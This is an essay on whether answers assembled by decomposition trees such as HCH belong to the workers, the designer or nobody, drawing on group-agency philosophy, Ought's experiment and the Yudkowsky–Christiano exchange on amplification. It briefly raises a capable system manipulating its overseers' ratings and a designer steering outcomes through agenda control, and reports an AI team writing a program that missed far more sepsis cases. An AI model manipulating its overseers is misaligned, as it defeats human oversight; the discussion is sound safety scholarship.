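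The table is enough to prove it for three workers. Anonymity and systematicity mean that the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on how many workers accept it. Two workers accept A, two accept B, and two accept "not both A and B", so the group has to treat these three propositions alike. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, completeness forces it to accept "both A and B". But that implies A, which the group did not accept.

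A group that wants consistent judgments therefore has to give something up. It can let one member settle the difficult cases, try to bring its members' views closer together, or vote only on certain propositions and derive the others from them by logic. A decomposition tree takes the last approach, since the workers answer subquestions and nobody votes on the final answer. List and Pettit warn that members may disagree about which propositions should come first. Workers in a tree may never have the chance to discuss this, because the designer has already decided how questions split.

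### Why the judgment might be the group's own

Pettit thinks that groups with a purpose are under heavy pressure to keep their judgments consistent, even if that means overruling their members. He imagines a political party that announces in March, after a majority vote, that it will not raise taxes. In June, after another majority vote, it announces that it will spend more on defence. In September it has to decide whether to spend more on everything else. A majority may vote for that too, even if every member's own views are consistent. But a party that made all three incompatible promises would be ridiculed. It can sometimes drop an old promise, but if it always did, nobody would take its promises seriously. So it often has to let its earlier decisions settle the new one.

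Pettit calls this "collectivizing reason". A group that does it has judgments that fit together as one person's should, but that can differ sharply from what its members think. He concludes that such a group is an intentional subject in its own right, with real beliefs and intentions. He admits that it is an odd one, because it could not exist without its members, relies on them for perception and memory, and usually has views only on the narrow matters related to its purpose.

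Most of the workers would have rejected "close the bridge", but by this reasoning the answer still belongs to the group because it follows from two findings that the workers collectively supported.

*What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* disputes the inference, using an empirical test based on how courts treat precedent. It concludes that the dilemma reveals a gap between the rationality people expect of an individual and the rationality they expect of a voting procedure, not between the attitudes of a group and those of its members. That makes the dilemma a lesson in designing institutions. The same argument could apply to the bridge, since anyone who knew the six replies and the both-yes rule could work out the recommendation without mentioning a group mind.

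Pettit could grant that last point, because he does not claim that a group is anything over and above its organised members. But the bridge tree supports his view less well than a court does. A judge who votes on contract and breach also has an opinion about liability, which the court's verdict can contradict, whereas a worker who has never heard of the plan to close the bridge has no opinion about closure. The last column of the table shows only what the workers would have thought, so the tree's answer doesn't overrule anybody's actual judgment. This could mean that the answer is all the more the group's own, or equally that nobody made the judgment at all.

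Because the workers don't know what their replies are for, the tree does avoid strategic voting, a problem that critics have raised against List and Pettit. If worker 2 knew the rule and wanted the bridge to stay open, worker 2 could keep it open by falsely answering "no" to the safety question. Worker 3 could do the same with the ambulance question. The group's "findings" would then reflect what its members wanted, and explaining the group's behaviour by its beliefs would be misleading.

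### Whether a tree meets the conditions

Representation is the easiest condition for the bridge tree to meet. The overseer relies on a recorded "yes" to the safety question much as a person relies on a belief. Aims are harder to find. A tree that advises on bridges and then proves lemmas doesn't seem to have an aim of its own in either case. Answering whatever question it receives could count as an aim, but a minimal one. In the bridge case, the concern for safety and ambulances is built into the both-yes rule, which the workers may never see and might not agree with. As for acting, the tree only gives advice, but so do many committees.

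Consistency over time is a more serious obstacle. Suppose the council returns in September to ask whether a new bus route should cross the old bridge. A new overseer with new workers might ask about journey times and passenger numbers and recommend the route. Nobody involved would know about an earlier tree's answer that the bridge was unsafe. Pettit's party is bound by the promise it made in March, but these two trees share no history that would bind the second to the first's answer. It would be strange to call them one agent that had changed its mind.

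A group may qualify as an agent even if it is short-lived. Pettit includes juries and appointments committees among groups with a purpose, and they often disband after one decision. But jurors sit in the same room and can notice when their findings clash. The best candidate for a group agent here is probably an organisation that runs many trees, stores the answers and requires later workers to check new answers against old ones. The shared external memory in Zhu's description of strong HCH would make this possible. Pettit (2023) lists five elements of group agency: flexibility in pursuing purposes, acquiescence by individuals, authorising a voice for the group, constructing that voice, and a capacity for commitment. The bridge overseer could provide the voice. The organisation could stand by a reply afterwards, which a tree that dissolves after replying cannot do.

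Pettit also considers the objection that behaviour is not a sign of agency if it comes from "remote control or advance rigging". He sets this aside for ordinary groups because their members form the judgments themselves. The bridge workers, too, form the judgments about safety and ambulances. But if they had no part in choosing the rule that turns those judgments into advice, the objection is stronger against a tree than against a committee.

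### Acting together without knowing it

Many philosophers would look for a group in its members' intentions before asking whether its judgments are consistent. Michael Bratman has the most detailed account of this kind. His *A Planning Theory of Acting Together* (2022) describes two people who share an intention to travel to Boston. Each intends that they travel together, and that this happen partly through the other's intention, which rules out throwing the other person into the boot of the car. They also intend their detailed plans to fit together and intend to respond to each other along the way. Other things being equal, each will keep the intention if and only if the other does. All of this is largely out in the open between them.

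The workers at the old bridge fall well short. Worker A cannot intend that "we" advise the council, because worker A has never heard that the council asked anything. If worker A doesn't know that anyone else is involved, worker A also cannot respond to the others or fit in with their plans. Bratman calls a related case "prepackaged cooperation". Shapiro's *Massively Shared Agency* (2011) illustrates it with two singers who come in by looking at their watches instead of listening to each other. Although the singers planned the duet together, their singing is not a shared activity in Bratman's sense, and the bridge workers did not even plan together.

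Margaret Gilbert's account instead requires a joint commitment to act "as a body". In her view the parties create this commitment together, so none of them can cancel it alone and each owes it to the others to do their part. Gilbert writes in *Shared intention and personal intentions* that her account can accommodate large groups, but the workers' ignorance of one another is an obstacle to joint commitment. If worker B goes home early, the overseer may have grounds for complaint, but worker A has none, because A and B never committed themselves to anything together.

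Bratman presents his conditions as sufficient for acting together and leaves open whether they are necessary, so a tree could fail to meet them and still be a group activity. Shapiro argues that the conditions are too strict. In his example, Abel pays Baker to scrape the old paint off a house and separately pays Charlie to repaint it. Halfway through, Charlie threatens to quit, and Baker shrugs because he will get his money anyway. Baker never intended that the two of them paint the house. Yet if Charlie stays and the work gets done, Shapiro thinks they painted the house together, and did so intentionally. He expects most large undertakings to include people like Baker.

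Shapiro's alternative relies on a shared plan. Someone designs the plan at least partly so that the members can carry out the activity, and each member accepts it, which includes letting the others do their parts. The members follow their parts and settle conflicts peacefully and openly, and all of this is common knowledge among them. They need not know the plan in detail, as long as they could find out what it requires of them and of the people they are likely to deal with.

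This makes the result depend on a fairly small feature of the tree. The tree could count as a shared activity if the designer tells workers that their replies will go into a larger answer and lets them look up the rest, even if nobody looks, but not if the workers believe that each question stands alone. Shapiro's account concerns whether people act together, and a group could do that without having a judgment of its own, just as Abel's painters have no collective opinion about the house.

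Pettit thinks shared awareness is not enough for a group to have a mind, because members could be fully aware of a convention that produces contradictory decisions. But he agrees that something in the members' behaviour has to justify attributing judgments to the group, and he expects the explanation to involve conventions and common knowledge. So a tree of completely uninformed workers would be a doubtful case for Pettit too, however consistent its answers were.

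### A ship's navigation team

Some accounts of distributed cognition, which treat thinking as something that can spread across several people and their tools, have no such requirement. The best-known study is *Cognition in the Wild* (1995) by the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins, who observed navigation teams on a US Navy ship. Near land, two sailors on opposite sides of the ship sight landmarks and report the bearings by telephone. Another sailor records them, and a plotter draws them as lines on a chart. The ship is roughly where the lines cross. Hutchins describes the whole team and its instruments as a system that computes the ship's position, although the sailors who take the bearings cannot see the chart.

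One incident strengthens his case. The ship lost power while entering harbour and its main compass failed, so the team had to correct each bearing by hand, adding several numbers under time pressure. Without anyone proposing it, the plotter and the recorder settled into an efficient way of dividing the sums over the next few dozen bearings. Hutchins concluded that small local adjustments had produced this arrangement before any of the participants understood it.

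If a team can find a method that none of its members has thought of, it seems reasonable to credit a tree with a conclusion that none of its workers has drawn. But everyone on the ship knew that they were navigating it. They could overhear one another, and the senior sailors had usually done the junior jobs themselves, so they often caught mistakes. A decomposition tree deliberately removes most of this overlap, and with it much of what made the crew reliable. The ship also shows only that a group can compute a position, which is different from making a judgment that someone can be held to. Hutchins's account fits origin, since the answer came from the system as a whole, better than it fits adoption or answerability.

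### Papers that no author can vouch for

Large scientific collaborations are closer to a tree in this respect. The philosophers Huebner, Kukla and Winsberg describe what they call radically collaborative research, in which specialists at many sites contribute work that the others cannot properly check. A drug trial run in dozens of hospitals is a typical case. The contributors also make many small judgment calls, such as how much evidence is enough when one kind of mistake would do more harm than the other. These choices depend partly on values, and contributors may make them differently. No contributor can vouch for everything in the resulting paper.

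The bridge workers face the same sort of choice. Worker A might reply "unsafe" on slight evidence because a collapse would be terrible. Worker B might demand strong evidence before agreeing that ambulances have another route. Both workers report only their conclusions, so the overseer can't tell that they used different standards of evidence. This is also a problem for List and Pettit's approach, because a group's judgments can be consistent while resting on standards that no single person would combine.

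Huebner, Kukla and Winsberg doubt that the ordinary idea of an author fits some of these papers. Other philosophers, including K. Brad Wray, would recognise a collective author. The disagreement may partly be about what authors are for. *What's the point of authors?* distinguishes five things that naming an author does: it allocates credit, constructs a speaker, helps readers judge credibility, supports accountability and creates an intellectual marketplace. A collective could do some of these without doing the others. The bridge group could be the speaker behind the recommendation and share the credit for it, even if none of its members could defend all of it.

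If the tree's stored record included each worker's standards, an investigator could discover that workers A and B had applied different ones, but the group would still never have examined its answer.

### When every member is the same person

The discursive dilemma arises only when members of a group disagree. Copies of Hugh start with the same knowledge, values and habits, so they will disagree only if one of them makes a mistake or if they have seen different things.

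Suppose that Hugh's settled view would be yes to both bridge questions, and that each copy wrongly replies no with probability e, independently each time. With three copies, the pattern in the table appears with probability

$$6e^2(1-e)^4.$$

At an error rate of 10% that is about 4%, and at 1% it is about 0.06%. When it does appear, the majority on each question is right and two of the three copies have made a mistake. The gap between the group's answer and its members' answers is then no sign of a separate mind. The vote has simply corrected some of Hugh's errors. At the 10% rate, voting on the two questions leads to the closure that Hugh would endorse about 94% of the time, against about 91% for a vote on closure itself. (This advantage is not general. If Hugh's settled view were yes to one question and no to the other, a vote on closure would do slightly better.)

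Copies who have read different material can disagree without any of them making a mistake. One might have read the summary of the inspection report and another the appendix on the foundations. Their disagreement should mostly disappear once both have read everything, though it looks more like a real difference of opinion than one caused by a mistake. Pettit's three employees, by contrast, could share all their evidence and still disagree about whether the loss of pay was bearable.

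List also proved that majority voting produces consistent judgments when an odd number of people can be lined up so that, on every proposition, those who accept it are all to one side of those who reject it. The majority's judgments are then those of the person in the middle. The three bridge workers can't be lined up this way. Copies of Hugh who agree about everything can stand in any order, and the one in the middle has Hugh's judgments. The group's judgments are therefore the same as Hugh's, and the group has none that belong to it separately.

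In some ways, copies seem to fit the accounts that start from intentions better than strangers do. Each Hugh knows how the tree works, knows that the others know, and can predict their intentions by consulting his own. But Bratman's travellers keep their intentions partly because of each other, and one would stay at home if the other dropped out. The copies may not depend on each other in this way. If Hugh is the sort of person who would lose interest in the bridge, all the copies may lose interest at the same moment without any of them responding to the others. They also have little to bargain over, since they want the same things.

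How much the copies count as a group probably depends on how long they live apart. After fifteen minutes, two copies differ by little more than what each has just read. After ten years in different towns, they might have different friends, politics and opinions, and could disagree as much as the members of any other committee, but HCH stops each copy long before that.

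## The view that the answer belongs to whoever designed the scheme

Whether a tree contains copies of one person or a group of strangers, somebody else usually decides how it splits questions and combines the replies. The designer of the bridge tree may have written the both-yes rule before anyone on the council thought of closing the bridge. William Saunders, an AI safety researcher who worked on Ought's experiments, argued in 2019 that a common way of picturing HCH leaves out this design work. He was writing about safety, not ownership, but his three pictures of what happens at a node also show how the answer could come to belong to the designer.

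### From Bob to Alice

Saunders calls one picture of the tree Mechanical Turk, after Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. In it, a hired worker called Bob works at one node. He uses his own judgment both to answer questions and to split them into smaller ones, so anyone who trusts the tree is mostly trusting that Bob means well and reasons as other people do.

In the Lookup Table picture, which has no Bob, a team of safety researchers led by Alice writes down 100 million questions that they believe cover all human reasoning. For each question, they also write the subquestions to ask and a short piece of code for combining the replies. Each node just looks up its question and follows the entry.

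In the Overseer's Manual picture, Bob now has a manual, written by Alice's team, on how to split questions safely. The team has tried it out on many people like Bob, so they know roughly what he will do. Saunders regards this Bob as a compressed lookup table, needed only because the full table would be too long to write. He compares this to translation. Nobody could list the German for every possible ten-word English sentence, but a trained person can translate any of them.

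Worker A's question, "Is the old bridge unsafe?", shows how the judgment moves from Bob to Alice. Under Mechanical Turk, Bob decides whether a bridge that is safe on foot but too weak for a lorry counts as unsafe. Under Lookup Table, Alice's team decided that when it wrote the entry, perhaps years earlier. Under Overseer's Manual, the team might have written "call a bridge unsafe if it cannot carry the vehicles that use it now". Bob then replies by comparing the inspection report with that sentence, so he is applying Alice's standard.

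Control also shifts from the worker to the designer. If a second worker with the same manual would give the same reply, it makes little difference that Bob was on duty. His claim to the answer therefore weakens as the manual gets better at making replies consistent. Alice's team wants that consistency because its tests would be of little use if replies varied from one worker to the next.

A table may belong to someone other than the person who designed the tree. Saunders had pointed out earlier that if a node can receive only a limited set of messages, someone could record what a person does with each message and then replace the person with the record. He estimated that 100 million possible messages, the number Christiano felt fairly safe with, corresponds to about ten words of ordinary English. A table compiled by watching Bob would contain Bob's judgments even after he retired. The entries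 in Saunders's Lookup Table are Alice's because her team composed them.

Saunders thought the Mechanical Turk picture was an incomplete reason to trust HCH. He found it hard to believe that a large tree of Bobs would never hand control to some unsafe process, by accident or on purpose. In another discussion he said that, as he understood Christiano's approach, the workers' good intentions guarantee only that none of them is trying to sabotage the tree, and the rest of the safety comes from people who thought carefully in advance about how the workers should act. If that is right, the designer has the strongest claim to the answer in the trees that safety researchers would be most willing to use.

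### How much is left to Bob

Wei Dai, who had debated these proposals with Christiano at length, replied that the Lookup Table and Overseer's Manual pictures have a drawback. Part of the appeal of Christiano's approach was that an AI would learn to reason in ways people endorse. Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, had contrasted this with approaches that need researchers to notice and formally solve every critical problem of reasoning before they build the system. If Alice's team has to write every entry, or if Bob only unpacks what the team wrote, that work falls to the researchers again.

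Saunders agreed "to some extent". The team needs a way to find and fix all the mistakes in a lookup table, which could take a lot of work. A person with a manual can do a little better, for example by noticing a typing error in a question and answering what the sender meant. Saunders added that workers who see only tiny messages won't be able to correct much. He also thought a table could be more forgiving than a compact formal theory, because the team can make it more robust by adding entries. It could include misspelled versions of every question, or a thousand extra questions just to check that nothing has gone wrong.

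Another commenter worried that errors would build up, as in a game of telephone, because each worker understands words slightly differently. Saunders proposed putting definitions and examples in the manual. This would probably help, but every definition also takes a decision away from Bob.

In an earlier exchange with Christiano, Wei Dai doubted that much of Bob would remain. He found it hard to imagine how workers who see only tiny inputs could be trained to detect ambiguity reliably, unless the training amounted to "execute this hand-coded algorithm". Christiano agreed that a small set of starting rules could not detect ambiguity reliably, but he did not share the suspicion that workable rules would have to be coded by hand. He hoped for rules that would produce a good understanding of users as the tree grew.

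This hope complicates Alice's claim. If it came true, her team would have written the starting rules, but the tree would have worked out most of what it needed to answer a particular question. Bob would still own whatever he does when the manual doesn't cover a case. Ownership under Overseer's Manual could therefore vary from question to question, with Alice responsible for the standard cases and Bob for the unusual ones.

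### One set of judgments, three sets of verdicts

Saunders's pictures are imaginary, but in 2020 Ought published an experiment in which the designer's contribution is unusually easy to separate from the workers'. Human participants evaluated arguments about film reviews, with no machine learning involved.

An expert read a review by the critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert had to be at least 90% confident either that the claim was right or that it was wrong. The expert then built an argument for the claim out of subclaims, with quotations from the review supporting each one. A second expert, who had also read the review, added quotations meant to undermine each step.

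Each judge saw one step of the argument, without the review, and gave a percentage. At the top of the tree, judges estimated how likely the main claim was if all the subclaims were true. Lower down, they estimated how likely a subclaim was given the quotations. Of the 51 trees, 49 received at least four judgments on every step, and these contained 24 true claims and 25 false ones. Ought collected 2,722 judgments on them across three versions of each tree: the bare claim, the claim with quotations, and the full tree with subclaims and quotations. The full trees, with about four steps each, received 1,552 of the judgments.

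Ought accepted a claim only if every step in its tree passed. Several people had judged each step, and they often disagreed widely, so the experimenters had to choose two numbers to decide whether a step passed.

The percentile determines which of the judges' estimates counts. If four judges give 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the 25th percentile is 17.5%, a quarter of the way up the ordered list. The 50th percentile is the median, and the 1st is very close to the lowest estimate. The estimate at the chosen percentile has to exceed the threshold. A low percentile lets a single doubtful judge make a step fail, while the median requires about half the judges to be doubtful.

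Three invented steps, each with five judges, show how much depends on these numbers. The column headings are settings that Ought reported.

| Judges' estimates (%) | 1st percentile, threshold 29% | 25th percentile, threshold 50% | 50th percentile, threshold 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30, 55, 70, 80, 90 | Pass (31) | Pass (55) | Fail (70) |
| 35, 40, 80, 85, 90 | Pass (35) | Fail (40) | Pass (80) |
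| 20, 60, 80, 85, 90 | Fail (22) | Pass (60) | Pass (80) |

Each step fails under exactly one setting. Ought applied the same three settings to its real judgments on the full trees, with the results below. Precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, recall is the share of true claims that Ought accepted, and accuracy is the share of all 49 verdicts that were right.

| Percentile, threshold | Claims accepted | False claims among them | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
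|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st, 29% | 10 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 25th, 50% | 20 | 8 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 50th, 75% | 10 | 4 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

(The counts follow from the published rates. Ought's own discussion of the 25th-percentile setting lists nine false claims, not eight.)

The middle row has twice as many accepted claims as the top row, so at least ten claims changed verdict even though no judge changed an estimate. For those claims, the person who chose the setting controlled the answer.

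None of the settings did very well. Judges who saw only the bare claim gave a median estimate of 50% for both true and false claims, and when they had to guess, they were right about 20 of the 51 claims, so Ought describes this baseline as chance. Rejecting all 49 claims without reading anything would have scored 0.51. The median setting got 27 verdicts right, two more than rejecting every claim would have.

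Ought also searched for the settings that accepted the most true claims while keeping precision above 80%. For the full trees, these were the 1st percentile and a threshold of 23%, which accepted ten of the 24 true claims and one of the 25 false ones, for an accuracy of 0.69. Ought fitted these settings after the fact, and the same search gave an accuracy of 0.55 even for the bare claims, where the judges had no evidence.

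Ought was frank about these problems. It set a threshold in advance, but the setup changed so much that the threshold was no longer useful, and it chose the reported settings after seeing the data. Its own staff wrote the claims, knew the purpose of the experiment, and were told to write claims that suited two-level trees. The judges' instructions changed slightly during the experiment, and some judges worked on several steps of the same tree. Ought called the method brittle and couldn't show that the full trees did better than the version with quotations alone.

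The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how accurate such trees could be, but better evidence about the designer's influence, because every row of the results uses the same judgments. But that influence depended on the judges disagreeing. If every judge had put every step at 95%, all three settings would have accepted every claim.

The designers also affected the verdicts by limiting what people could say. One false claim was that a reviewer was glad to see a film's political statement distributed around the world despite a ban in China. The reviewer was excited that the film was spreading because of its artistic treatment of history, not its politics. The subclaims seemed to support the claim, and the judges missed the gap. The second expert could reply only with quotations from the review, so could not say that evidence was missing. Ought found that such overlooked gaps contributed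 to eight of its false positives, and it proposed letting the second expert make claims as well.

### Choosing the order of the votes

Political scientists call this kind of power agenda control and have studied it for decades. Suppose the council can close the old bridge, repair it or limit the weight of vehicles, and three workers rank these options.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
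|---|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 | Close | Repair | Limit |
| Worker 2 | Repair | Limit | Close |
| Worker 3 | Limit | Close | Repair |

Two workers prefer closing to repairing, two prefer repairing to a weight limit, and two prefer a weight limit to closing. This is a Condorcet cycle, which, like the discursive dilemma, can arise even when every worker is consistent. If the designer has the workers compare two options and then compare the winner with the third, the third option always wins, so the designer can produce any of the three answers by choosing the order. If closing and repairing go first, closing wins and then loses to the weight limit. If repairing and the weight limit go first, repairing wins and then loses to closing.

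Cycles are fairly rare with three workers and three options. If every ranking were equally likely, they would occur in 12 of 216 cases, or about 6%. Richard McKelvey showed in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (1976) that cycles become almost unavoidable when options vary along two or more dimensions, such as how much to spend and where. It follows from his theorem that someone who controls the agenda can almost always lead voters from any starting point to any other. In *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (1979), he used weaker assumptions about what voters want and found that the destination can even be one that every voter likes less than some available alternative.

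For example, suppose three districts share £12 million for road repairs, £4 million each, and each district's representative votes for whatever gives that district more. The chair first proposes £6 million each for districts 1 and 2 and nothing for district 3, and districts 1 and 2 vote for it. The chair then proposes £7 million for district 1, nothing for district 2 and £1 million for district 3, and districts 1 and 3 vote for it. Finally, the chair proposes nothing for district 1, £1 million for district 2 and £2 million for district 3, and districts 2 and 3 vote for it. After three honest majority votes, every district has less than it started with.

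The chair needs favourable conditions to do this. Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989), in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, point out that the agenda setter must know every voter's preferences, the voters must vote for what they prefer at each stage without thinking ahead, and nobody may restrict the number or order of proposals. If the rules required a last vote against the original division, as parliamentary procedure often does, all three representatives would vote to go back to £4 million each. Feld and colleagues also prove that moving an outcome towards the centre of the voters' preferences is much easier than moving it away. When the voters are nearly balanced around a central point, reaching an extreme result takes an impractically long series of votes that jumps back and forth across the range of options.

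A decomposition tree meets some of these conditions unusually well. Workers who don't know what a comparison is for can't vote strategically, and only the designer sets the order. The designer would rarely know human workers' preferences in advance, but if the nodes are AI models, the designer can run the same model on every comparison beforehand and then choose the order that gives the desired result.

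With AI models, a cycle can arise even when every worker is the same model. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4-Turbo compared answers from three other models in pairs. Its preferences were inconsistent in this way on roughly 4% to 8% of instructions, depending on which three models competed. The weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo was inconsistent on 21% to 23%. Both judges are old now, but according to *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026), studies have consistently found such inconsistency to be common, and worse in weaker judges. So a designer could have some agenda control even over a tree made entirely of copies of one model.

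Pooling many comparisons reduces the problem. Xu and colleagues found no complete cycles among twenty models once they averaged over all the instructions and showed each pair of answers in both orders. The ranking still depended on which single model the others were compared with, and they recommended comparing every model with every other. A tree that compared all pairs of options would also give the designer less control over the answer, though someone would still have to decide what to do if the results formed a cycle.

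Another remedy is to take the agenda away from the designer. *Propose or Vote* (2025) analyses a procedure in which each member of a group chooses either to make a proposal or to vote, but not both. If more than two members want to propose, two of them are picked at random. In a tree, some workers could suggest options for the bridge while others chose between them. The designer would then influence the answer only by setting a general procedure, which is much closer to writing an election law.

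### Writing the law and deciding the election

The best objection to the designer's claim comes from elections. Legislators have a great deal of influence over who wins, because the same ballots may elect one candidate if the law gives victory to whoever has the most votes, and another if it requires a run-off. Yet the voters decide the election, and nobody says that the legislators who chose the run-off did. In the same way, a designer who wrote the both-yes rule for every bridge in the country did not decide to close this one.

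The objection depends on what legislators normally know. They write the law before anyone votes, for many elections at once, and mostly can't tell whom it will favour. If they opened the ballots first and then chose whichever counting rule elected their friend, we would naturally say they had decided the election. Whether the designer of a tree decides its answer likewise depends on whether they could foresee that particular answer or steer the tree towards one they wanted.

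Whether choosing the bridge rule counts as deciding about the old bridge depends on whether the designer chooses before or after seeing the workers' replies. Suppose worker A replies that the bridge is unsafe and worker B replies that ambulances have no other route. The both-yes rule keeps the bridge open, while the rule "close any unsafe bridge" would close it. If the designer chose between the two rules last year, the choice affected the outcome but was not a decision about the old bridge. If the designer chooses after reading the replies, the designer is deciding whether to close it.

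Ought's experimenters were in the same position as the legislators with the open ballots. They could see the judgments, knew which claims were true, and could have found a setting that accepted a particular claim. They used this knowledge to study the method, and published several settings along with the data. Someone who fixed the percentile and threshold before collecting any judgments would have affected the verdicts just as much, but couldn't have chosen the settings to get a particular verdict.

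Recent work with AI agents also shows influence without foresight. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions set two goals that could not both be met: catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. Either a single agent did all the work, or one agent acted as project manager and divided the task among eight others, all running on the same model. With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower when a team wrote the program.

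The model and the goals were the same in both arrangements, so the difference came from the organisation of the work. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably close the gap, but it did close reliably when the manager both wrote down the safety requirements for the whole system and made one agent responsible for meeting them. A human designer therefore had a large effect on how many patients the program would miss, without writing any of the program.

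That effect would have been hard to predict. Mythos Preview had the largest gap of the five models on this task but the smallest on another, and Srinivasan and colleagues warn that no one can forecast how a team will behave from tests of a single agent. The first designer to set up such a team did not choose to miss those patients. A later designer who knows about the result and still leaves out the safety document and the responsible agent has a weaker excuse. Even that designer can foresee only a general tendency, not which patient the program will send home.

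Foresight cannot be the whole test, because Alice might fail it even with the lookup table. Her team wrote every entry, but with 100 million entries feeding into one another, running the tree may be the only practical way to learn its answer to a new question. Similarly, a programmer can lose at chess to a program they wrote. But the election objection is less persuasive here, because voters contribute judgments of their own, while the lookup table contains only the judgments of Alice's team. The council's question and the inspection report supply facts, and the team has already decided what follows from them. Alice therefore has a good claim to the answer in the sense of origin, even if it surprises her.

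Most trees fall between the lookup table and the general election law. The designer fixes the rules in advance, people or models make real judgments under them, and nobody can predict the result. An election with an unpredictable result belongs to the voters, who know that they are choosing a government and can see the candidates on their ballots. Worker A has only said that a bridge is unsafe, and doesn't know that anyone has proposed closing it. So even if the designer did not decide to close the bridge, it doesn't follow that the workers did.

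## The view that nobody decides the answer

If neither the designer nor the workers decided to close the old bridge, perhaps nobody did. Nobody decides where a traffic jam will form, although every driver in it chose that road. An assembled answer could likewise be the product of many deliberate acts by people who never chose the result.

### A stadium and a room

In *The Game*, the Soviet science-fiction writer Dneprov (1961) imagined 1,400 young mathematicians sitting in rows in a stadium. Professor Zarubin gives them rules for handling binary numbers, such as adding your own number to the one you receive and passing on the result. The narrator has to repeat only the first four digits of each number to the next team. By the third hour, the narrator has done this about seventy times and is bored.

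The next day Zarubin asks the participants who knows what they were doing, and nobody does. He asks who speaks Portuguese, and they all laugh. He then reads out a Portuguese sentence and tells them they translated it into Russian. They had acted as the parts of a computer, with the program stored in the Georgian delegation and the dictionary in the Russian one.

Zarubin takes this as proof that machines cannot think, since the translation required no thinking from anyone in the stadium. A delegate, Golovin, objects that a single neuron has no thoughts either, and that many neurons produce a thought together. Zarubin asks whether the air was full of "machine superthoughts", and Golovin sits down.

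The American philosopher John Searle published a smaller version in 1980, now known as the Chinese Room. A man who knows no Chinese sits alone with a rule book written in English. People outside pass him slips of paper with Chinese characters on them. He looks up the shapes, copies out the characters the rules prescribe, and passes them back. The rules are so good that the people outside believe they are writing to a Chinese speaker. Searle argued that the man still understands no Chinese, and that following a program therefore can't be enough for understanding.

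The best-known objection is the systems reply, which is close to what Golovin said in the stadium. It holds that the man is only one part of a system that includes the rule book and the slips, and that the system as a whole understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, so that the whole system would be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word. A defender can insist that the man's head would contain an understanding that isn't his.

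The systems reply does not by itself show that a whole system can decide, though perhaps a system that can understand can also decide. A system might understand Chinese well enough to translate both sides of a quarrel without taking a side. To decide anything, it would also need something like the aims that List and Pettit require of a group agent.

The Chinese Room is also awkward for the view that a tree of Hughs gives Hugh's own judgment. One man carries out every step in the room, and the replies still aren't his. So having the same person at every node is not enough, and what he understands there must also matter. The bridge tree does much better than the room here, because Worker A knows what makes a bridge unsafe and the overseer knows what the council asked.

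In both thought experiments, someone other than the people following the instructions understood a great deal. Zarubin chose the sentence and wrote the program, and whoever wrote Searle's rule book presumably knew Chinese. The translation had an author in a loose sense, though it was none of the 1,400 people on the grass. A tree that answers a question its designer could not have answered would better support the view that nobody decides, and safety researchers want to use trees for such questions.

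### How far good intentions reach

Eliezer Yudkowsky considered trees of this kind in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018). His concern was safety, and the post includes Christiano's replies to many of his points.

Yudkowsky began with the point, which he expected Christiano to accept, that a system of aligned parts, meaning parts whose aims fit what people want from them, is not necessarily aligned as a whole. Zarubin had inferred that the whole understood nothing because no part did. Someone who trusts a tree because every worker means well makes the same kind of inference about alignment, and it is no more reliable.

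Yudkowsky thinks a person's good intentions affect the world through what that person understands. A kind clerk can refuse to stamp a cruel order only if the clerk can read it. If a large system understands something that none of its members do, their kindness has no obvious way to influence that part of what the system does.

Yudkowsky had also pressed Christiano on what a tree would look like in practice, before distillation. Christiano described people who each live for a single day and route messages using one another's phone numbers, and said nobody would have any concept of the whole. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", a name Christiano seemed to find amusing but perhaps not inappropriate.

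Yudkowsky observed that the man in Searle's room is powerless to express "their own taste in restaurant orders". Suppose a waiter passes in a slip to ask what the room would like for dinner, and the rules lead the man to copy out an order for noodles, which he hates. The room may have chosen noodles if the systems reply is right, or perhaps nobody chose anything, if Searle is right. The man did not choose them on either view, so we can see that the order wasn't his without settling the dispute about understanding.

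For a harder case, Yudkowsky imagined copies of one bright worker, each running for at most a day. The worker starts with only concrete arithmetic and can understand algebra by the evening. Yudkowsky asked how a system of such workers could ever invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks. Training adjusts a network's numerical settings to reduce its errors, and it works better with information about the error's curvature, which is how its slope changes as the settings change. The full table of this information, the Hessian, has a trillion entries for a network with a million settings. Hessian-free optimisation uses the curvature without writing out the table.

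The method was already slightly out of date in 2018, but Yudkowsky chose it because he knew of no everyday comparison that would let someone without calculus use it in a design. As with the relativity textbook Christiano imagined, every copy starts afresh, and a note that uses calculus doesn't help someone who would need weeks to learn it. The notes seem to have to become instructions that a worker can follow without understanding them, such as which symbol to write next. The workers would then be like the mathematicians in the stadium. Yudkowsky compared them to an immortal dog trained to operate a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes one symbol at a time.

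The people doing the tasks could break the rules and write a different symbol whenever they liked, but this wouldn't help them much. They would not know whether the optimisation served a good or bad purpose, so they could not tell when to interfere. In Dneprov's example, a student from Saratov gets dizzy and bored and leaves the stadium early, and the last word of the translation comes out as "ekkedt" instead of "effort". She probably changed the answer, but she could not have used it to say anything she wanted.

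A system could instead let the workers' wishes affect the answer by searching for whatever they rate highest, but Yudkowsky expected anything much smarter than the workers to manipulate their ratings.

### Christiano's reply

Christiano called these legitimate difficulties and largely agreed with Yudkowsky's account of them, but said he had never argued that a system of aligned parts is aligned. In his view, specific optimisation pressures make a system misaligned, and a designer can try to keep them out. His plan was to start with weak agents that contain no harmful optimisation, combine them in a way that makes them more capable without introducing harmful optimisation, and repeat.

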